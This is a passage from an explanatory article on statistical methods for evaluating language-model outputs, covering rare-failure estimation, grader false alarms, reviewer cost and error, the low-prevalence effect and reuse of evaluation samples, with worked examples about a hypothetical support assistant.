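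These tests used small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, because checking the estimates takes a lot of sampling. The estimates were also rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million typically came within a factor of about 16 of the true rate.

Other methods have failed at such low rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated how often random inputs would make a small model choose a particular token, at rates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Importance sampling over the inputs often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero, so a zero from this method is not evidence that a failure never happens. A method that recombined parts of the model's activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the rate.

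### Focusing on promising partial answers

Weighted ensemble sampling leaves the model unchanged. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapted it from physics simulations. The model starts many answers at once and pauses every few tokens. Software groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, copies some from the small, risky groups and drops some from the large, safe ones. It then adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

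For example, suppose the model starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two begin to look risky. The software replaces all 100 with 50 copies drawn from the risky pair and 50 drawn from the other 98. Each risky copy now has a weight of 0.0004, and each safe one has a weight of 0.0196. If the model finishes all 100 copies and the only failures are five risky ones, the estimated failure rate is $5\times0.0004=0.2\%$. At that rate, 100 ordinary samples would contain at least one failure only 18% of the time.

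The estimate is unbiased no matter how the software groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it less precise. Liu, Didier and colleagues tested the method on a small story-writing model whose toxicity rate on one prompt was about one in 80,000. The best grouping, which used the model's internal activations early on and a toxicity score later, was 2.16 times as efficient as direct sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient. Even with the best grouping and 14,336 samples, the standard deviation between runs was about 1.6 times the toxicity rate.

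The researchers also tested harmful requests on larger models, with failure rates as high as about 4%. The method's samples remain usable if people later broaden the definition of a failure. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, the method's estimates were off by 1% to 14% at the lowest threshold, compared with about 60% for two methods that had directed sampling toward the original definition.

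### Extrapolating from an amplified model

Safety training can make a failure too rare to measure, but it also leaves a record of what changed. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, uses a series of models between the tested model and a less safe version to estimate rare failure rates, and reports the saving in its title for Qwen 3 4B. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, developed this idea into a method with three steps:

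1. **Amplify.** Compare the token probabilities before and after safety training, then push them back in the opposite direction, past the original model, until failures become common.
2. **Locate.** Generate unlabelled answers at different strengths and measure how far the probabilities have moved. Use this to choose a strength at which failures are common but the rate still seems to be rising steadily.
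3. **Estimate.** Label about 1,000 answers at that strength and extrapolate back to the safety-trained model.

The extrapolation needs to know how quickly the failure rate changes with the strength $\alpha$. This comes from the same labelled answers:

$$\frac{d\log P(\alpha)}{d\alpha}=E\left[\frac{d\log p_\alpha(y)}{d\alpha}\;\middle|\;y\text{ is a failure}\right].$$

The failure rate $P(\alpha)$ is the sum of the probabilities $p_\alpha(y)$ of all failing answers. The slope of $\log P(\alpha)$ is therefore the average slope of $\log p_\alpha(y)$ over the failures in the sample, which software can calculate from their token probabilities.

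Suppose 12% of the amplified answers fail, and the slope implies that each step back divides the rate by 4. The estimated rate five steps back is then about one in 8,500. If the true factor were 5, the rate would be about one in 26,000, so a modest error in the slope can change the estimate threefold.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested the extrapolation method on code written by versions of Qwen3-8B. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates down to a few in 100,000. On short expressions, importance sampling from a point chosen with labelled tests was more accurate, with estimates typically off by a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for extrapolation, but it needed about four times as many labels. On whole functions, importance sampling sometimes missed the relevant failures. In one case, its estimate was less than 2% of the true rate, while extrapolation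 was off by no more than about a third. Extrapolation also had large errors on two functions, giving about an eighth of the direct count on one and five times the direct count on the other.

The table compares the savings. They aren't directly comparable, because the models, failures and measures of cost differ.

| Method | Rarest failures tested | Reported saving over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
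| Importance sampling with altered activations (Angell and colleagues) | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Importance sampling with altered weights (Yang and colleagues) | 1 in a billion | Over 800 times more efficient below 1 in 10 million |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu, Didier and colleagues) | About 1 in 100,000 | 2.16 times more efficient with the best grouping on one prompt |
| Amplify, locate, estimate (Reichherzer and colleagues) | A few in 100,000 | About 1,000 labels instead of up to hundreds of thousands, plus unlabelled answers |

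Most of these methods need the model's weights, activations or full token probabilities, so they rarely work on a model that a company can only use online.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

These experiments used an automated grader to identify failures. If real failures are rare enough, most of the outputs that even an accurate grader flags will be false alarms.

Suppose the support assistant reveals private details in one answer out of 10,000. A grader catches 90% of these failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of good answers. In a million answers, it flags 90 of the 100 failures and about 5,000 good answers. About 98% of its flags are false alarms, and the measured failure rate is 0.51%, about 50 times the true rate.

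Dobi and colleagues recommend correcting the measured rate when false alarms matter, using the same formula as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*:

$$\frac{\text{measured rate}-f}{r-f}=\frac{0.509\%-0.5\%}{0.9-0.005}\approx0.01\%,$$

where $f$ is the share of good answers that the grader flags and $r$ is the share of failures it catches. But the company has to know $f$ extremely well. If people checked the grader's verdicts on 2,000 good answers, the standard error of $f$ would be 0.16 percentage points, 16 times the failure rate the company is trying to measure.

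Making failures more common doesn't remove this problem by itself. In the earlier example, the altered model's 500 answers contain about 50 failures. The grader catches 45 of them and wrongly flags about two good answers. Each real failure has a weight of 0.001 and each good answer has a weight of about 1.1, so the two false alarms together count about 50 times as much as the 45 real failures. The estimate is again about 0.5%.

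People can now check every flag, because reviewing 47 answers takes about an hour and a half. Removing the two false alarms lowers the estimate to 0.009%. People can also look for failures that the grader missed, since there are about five among the 453 unflagged answers, compared with ten among 995,000 in ordinary traffic. Reviewing all 500 answers would take about 17 hours, but it wouldn't reveal failures that the altered model rarely produces.

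Pinterest also has people check its automated grader. Dobi and colleagues send them a random subsample drawn with the same selection probabilities as the main sample, because a more convenient set of examples could give the wrong error rates for the grader. When the measured rate jumps, experts review the flagged items that influence it most before accepting the change as real.

Reading the flagged outputs can also show that a test is measuring the wrong thing. One of Reichherzer and colleagues' tasks was to write a function that converts data files without letting a malicious file run code. Direct counts gave 5 failures in 50,000 programs for one version of the model and 8 in 100,000 for another. All 13 failing programs loaded files safely, and failed the security test only because they mishandled an error message.

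## Reviewer time, reviewer error and reuse of judgments

The savings so far are in number of reviews, but companies pay for reviewers' time, and the answers a selection rule selects often take longer to judge. A reviewer can approve a reply about opening hours at a glance, while judging one about a disputed refund may require looking up the order and the policy.

Suppose hard answers take the support company's reviewers three times as long as easy ones, and the average over the pool is still two minutes. Reviewing 300 uniformly sampled answers then takes ten hours. Neyman allocation gives the same precision with 177 reviews, 41% fewer. But about 80 of those reviews are of hard answers, compared with 60 in the uniform sample, so the work takes eight hours, only 20% less.

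The company can do better by including cost in the allocation. Neyman allocation makes an extra review equally useful in every stratum. If a review in stratum $h$ takes $c_h$ minutes, an extra minute should be equally useful instead, which gives

$$n_h \propto \frac{W_hS_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}.$$

The ratio of reviews per hard answer to reviews per easy answer is now smaller by a factor of $\sqrt3$. The company needs more reviews than under Neyman allocation, but they take 25% less time in total than the reviews under uniform sampling. All four designs in the table are equally precise.

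| Method | Easy answers | Hard answers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 240 | 60 | 10.0 |
| Strata, reviews in proportion to size | 197 | 49 | 8.2 |
| Neyman allocation | 97 | 80 | 8.0 |
| Neyman allocation, adjusted for cost | 130 | 61 | 7.5 |

After accounting for reviewer time, ordinary Neyman allocation is barely better than reviewing each stratum in proportion to its size. It would be worse if hard answers took more than about 3.3 times as long to review as easy ones.

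Zouhar and colleagues studied this problem in machine translation, where some texts take less than ten seconds to judge and others more than three minutes. Texts with low metric scores tended to take longer (a correlation of 0.33). They predicted the time for each text from its length and used software to choose the most useful set that fitted a time budget. The predicted times correlated only weakly with the actual times (0.24).

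Allowing for time raised the accuracy of random selection from 91.6% to 93.9%, presumably because the software could fit in more short texts. The best rule, which favors texts whose metric scores vary most between systems, reached 94.8%, so most of the improvement came from choosing texts that were quick to judge. This rule's lead over random selection was 0.9 points, about half the best rule's lead when time was ignored. Rules that used only the source text reached at most 94.3%, which is hardly distinguishable from random selection.

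### Repeat reviews or more answers

Reviewers also make mistakes and disagree. When Boubdir and colleagues asked people to compare two models' answers, the annotators agreed about 70% of the time on average. Agreement is probably lower on selected items, because questions that are hard for a model are often ambiguous to people too. A company can ask several people to judge the same answer, but that leaves fewer reviews for other answers.

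*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that one label per item is usually best for deciding which of two classifiers is better. If each label is right with probability $q > 1/2$ and the classifiers' true accuracies differ by $\epsilon$, the measured difference averages $(2q-1)\epsilon$, so label errors shrink the average difference but don't reverse it. With $q=0.8$, a majority vote of three people is right 89.6% of the time, which makes the average measured difference 32% larger. Using the same number of labels to label three times as many items once each makes the difference 73% larger relative to its standard error.

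Dorner and Hardt proved the result for large samples and found no exception in nearly five billion numerical tests of smaller samples. The result can fail if the labels systematically favor the worse classifier, or if finding more items is expensive.

In their setting, one label scores both classifiers. Reviewers of free text have to judge each version's answer separately, so their errors can create differences where none exist. Suppose the support company's reviewers get 5% of verdicts wrong, independently and in both directions. The comparison that needed 996 pairs would then need about 2,170. Having three reviewers judge every answer would reduce that to 1,140 pairs but require 3,430 pair reviews, so single reviews are still more efficient.

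Estimating a failure rate is different, because reviewer errors don't cancel. With the same 5% error rate, reviewers would fail 11.8% of the assistant's answers on average, when the true rate is 7.6%. Most of the excess comes from good answers that reviewers fail by mistake, since good answers are much more common. Neither reviewing more answers once each nor using importance weights would remove this bias. The table shows ways the company could use 300 reviews of uniformly sampled answers. Total error is the square root of the mean squared error.

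| How the company uses 300 reviews | Answers judged | Average estimate | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review each | 300 | 11.8% | 4.6 points |
| Three reviews each, majority decides | 100 | 8.2% | 2.8 points |
| Two reviews each, a third if they disagree | 143 | 8.2% | 2.4 points |
| Second review only after a fail, which must be confirmed | 268 | 7.1% | 1.7 points |

Having a second reviewer confirm each reported failure works best here because it removes most false alarms and adds few reviews. This depends on reviewers missing few real failures. If each reviewer independently missed 30% of them, only 49% would be caught by the first reviewer and confirmed by the second.

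Other studies favor repeating judgments selectively. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) simulated people labelling images and stopped requesting labels for an image once the combined label was reliable enough. This covered roughly 23% to 50% more images on the same budget. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that software could partly predict how much ratings would vary from an item's content, which would let an evaluator assign more people to contested items. But its models often underestimated disagreement on items that split people into opposing camps, where extra reviewers would be most useful.

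*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few people's labels predict those of a whole panel, using three collections of conversations labelled for emotion. The second additional label on an item improved the predictions only about a third as much as the first. Spreading labels over more items beat concentrating them on fewer in all 15 budget settings, though one of the differences wasn't statistically significant.

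Collecting many opinions per item is worthwhile when the evaluator wants to measure the range of opinion. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated a model that answers as people do and a worse one with random noise in its answers, then looked for the smallest number of ratings that could tell them apart. On three datasets about toxic, unsafe or offensive text, comparing majority verdicts took 1,000 to 2,500 ratings, with one or two per item. Comparing the full spread of opinions took 500 to 1,000 ratings, with 80 to 140 per item. Each simulated model also gave as many answers per item as there were raters, so the larger panels benefited from more model outputs as well as more human opinions.

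*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) therefore recommends more items for measuring agreement with the majority, and often more than ten raters per item for capturing the range of views. The support company mostly needs to measure agreement with the majority, but a company deciding whether jokes are offensive may need the range of views.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

These calculations treat reviewers' errors as independent, but a reviewer who is too strict on one output tends to be too strict on others. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) examined a toxicity dataset in which the same people had rated whole batches of 20 comments. When the analysis ignored the batches, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect a difference in accuracy between two simulated models. Accounting for the batches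 raised the requirement to 2,500. The researchers tried only a few budgets, so the fivefold increase is approximate, and for some other measures the requirement only doubled.

Suppose the support company's reviewers differ in strictness, and the failure rates they would report have a standard deviation of 2 points. If three people share 300 uniformly sampled answers, the standard error rises from 1.5 points to 1.9. If 15 people share them, it rises only to 1.6. Keeping the three reviewers and using Neyman allocation also gives about 1.6, so hiring more reviewers for shorter shifts would help about as much as choosing the answers well. When the company compares two versions, the same person should judge both answers to a question, because most of the difference in strictness then cancels.

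### How rare failures change what reviewers notice

Selection also changes the share of failures in the queue. At the support company, a uniform sample contains 7.6% failures, a sample of 300 under Neyman allocation about 15%, and a queue of flagged answers 30%. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

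*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. It measured people's ability to tell targets from other things (sensitivity) separately from how much evidence they want before reporting a target (the criterion). When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Professionals didn't reliably differ from novices. The shift in criterion was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare.

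The true shift may be smaller, since small studies reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. The studies also tested visual search, which is a different task from reading a chatbot's answer. In some sorting tasks, the effect reverses. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people who got no feedback widened a category as examples of it became rarer. A reviewer who has seen only polite answers all week might start failing slightly curt ones.

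Both effects could distort a comparison between releases. If a new version fails less often, reviewers may miss more of its failures, which would exaggerate the improvement, or they may become stricter, which would hide it. Importance weights don't fix this, because they correct only for an answer's chance of selection. Mixing both versions' answers in one queue, in random order and without version labels, makes the same reviewer habits apply to both.

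*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that many attempts to reduce it have had little success. In earlier experiments, a short block of trials with frequent targets and feedback did help, making people more willing to report targets in later blocks where targets were rare.

The support company could add 40 known failures to a queue of 300 uniformly sampled answers. That would raise the share of failures in the queue from 7.6% to about 19% and let the company estimate how many failures its reviewers miss. If the reviewers caught 32 of the 40, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a standard error of about 6 points. The company would have to leave the planted answers out when calculating its failure rate, and the extra reading would take well over an hour.

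### Starting, waiting and computing

A selection rule that learns from verdicts needs some verdicts before it can help. The pilot of ten reviews per stratum described earlier would use only 20 of the company's 300 reviews with two strata, but 200 with 20 strata. *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (2026), which concerns searches for rare categories, notes that even 200 labels is a small budget for active learning. Its experiments add ten labels per round for up to 25 rounds, using stored labels instead of asking a person.

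In practice, each round also adds waiting time. If an outside contractor returns each batch the next day, 30 rounds of ten reviews take six working weeks, while three rounds of 100 take three days. Ten reviewers working in parallel could judge 300 answers in about an hour, but only one of them can work at a time if each answer is chosen based on the previous verdict. Zouhar and colleagues point out that organizations usually run human evaluations all at once or outsource them to people working at different times, so adaptive selection is possible only with tight control of the process. Their rules rank the items in advance, so reviewers can work down the list until the money runs out.

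Selecting outputs also takes computing. At the price assumed earlier for an automated grade, scoring the whole pool with a surrogate would cost as much as three hours of reviewers' time, while the cost-adjusted allocation saves only two and a half hours. The company avoids this expense because it can already tell easy questions from hard ones. Another company could score a random part of its pool, or use scores it has collected for another purpose.

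Somebody also has to build and maintain the system. If that takes 20 hours and each evaluation saves 2.5 hours, the company breaks even after eight evaluations.

### What the next version can reuse

A verdict on one answer, or a preference between two, doesn't reliably show how good the next version's answer will be, because that answer will probably be different. The company can reuse the question, and sometimes a reference answer, such as "refunds arrive within five days". Software or a person can check any version's answer against the reference.

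If a reference answer takes ten minutes to write and cuts each later check from two minutes to half a minute, it saves time overall once seven versions have been checked. Reference answers work for questions with a definite answer, such as those about a refund policy, as long as the policy doesn't change. They work much less well for an apology to an angry customer, because many different replies are acceptable.

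Questions chosen for one model can also be a poor choice for the next. Suppose the company keeps its sample of 165 easy and 135 hard questions, which was the best split for the old version, and the new version fails on 6% of easy questions and 5% of hard ones. The stratified estimate is still unbiased, but it is only as precise as one from about 235 uniformly sampled questions, so sampling all 300 uniformly would have been more precise.

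Reusing an old selection without weights can be unfair as well as imprecise. Zouhar and colleagues say their objection to choosing low-scoring texts also applies when the test is used on other models of the same kind as those used for selection. For example, if the selection models are all multilingual language models, the test may be unusually hard for multilingual language models in general.

A standing random sample avoids these problems. The company draws perhaps 300 questions uniformly from its traffic and has people judge every new version's answers to them. No version influenced the choice of questions, so the sample is equally fair to all of them. Without further judging, the company can also use the verdicts as pilot data for the next allocation and to check whether a selection rule would have helped. To estimate later how often the assistant fails on questions about gift cards,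 the company can look at the gift-card questions in the sample without working out selection probabilities.

Reusing the old verdicts could also halve the work of a paired comparison, because reviewers would read only the new version's answers. But a change in the reviewers' strictness would then look like a change in the model. With the 5% error rate assumed above, detecting a drift of 2 points would take about 950 repeat reviews of old answers, which would use up nearly all the saving in the 996-pair comparison. For differences that small, the same reviewers should judge both versions together.

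A standing sample also becomes less representative over time. Customers' questions change, so the company has to replace some of the sample regularly. Engineers who see the questions may also fix those particular answers without improving the rest. Dorner and Hardt cite a reassuring case, in which researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs. Classifiers scored lower on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed. A stable ranking is less reassuring for a company that needs the failure rate itself, so it should keep the sample away from the engineers and give them failures from a separate, targeted queue.
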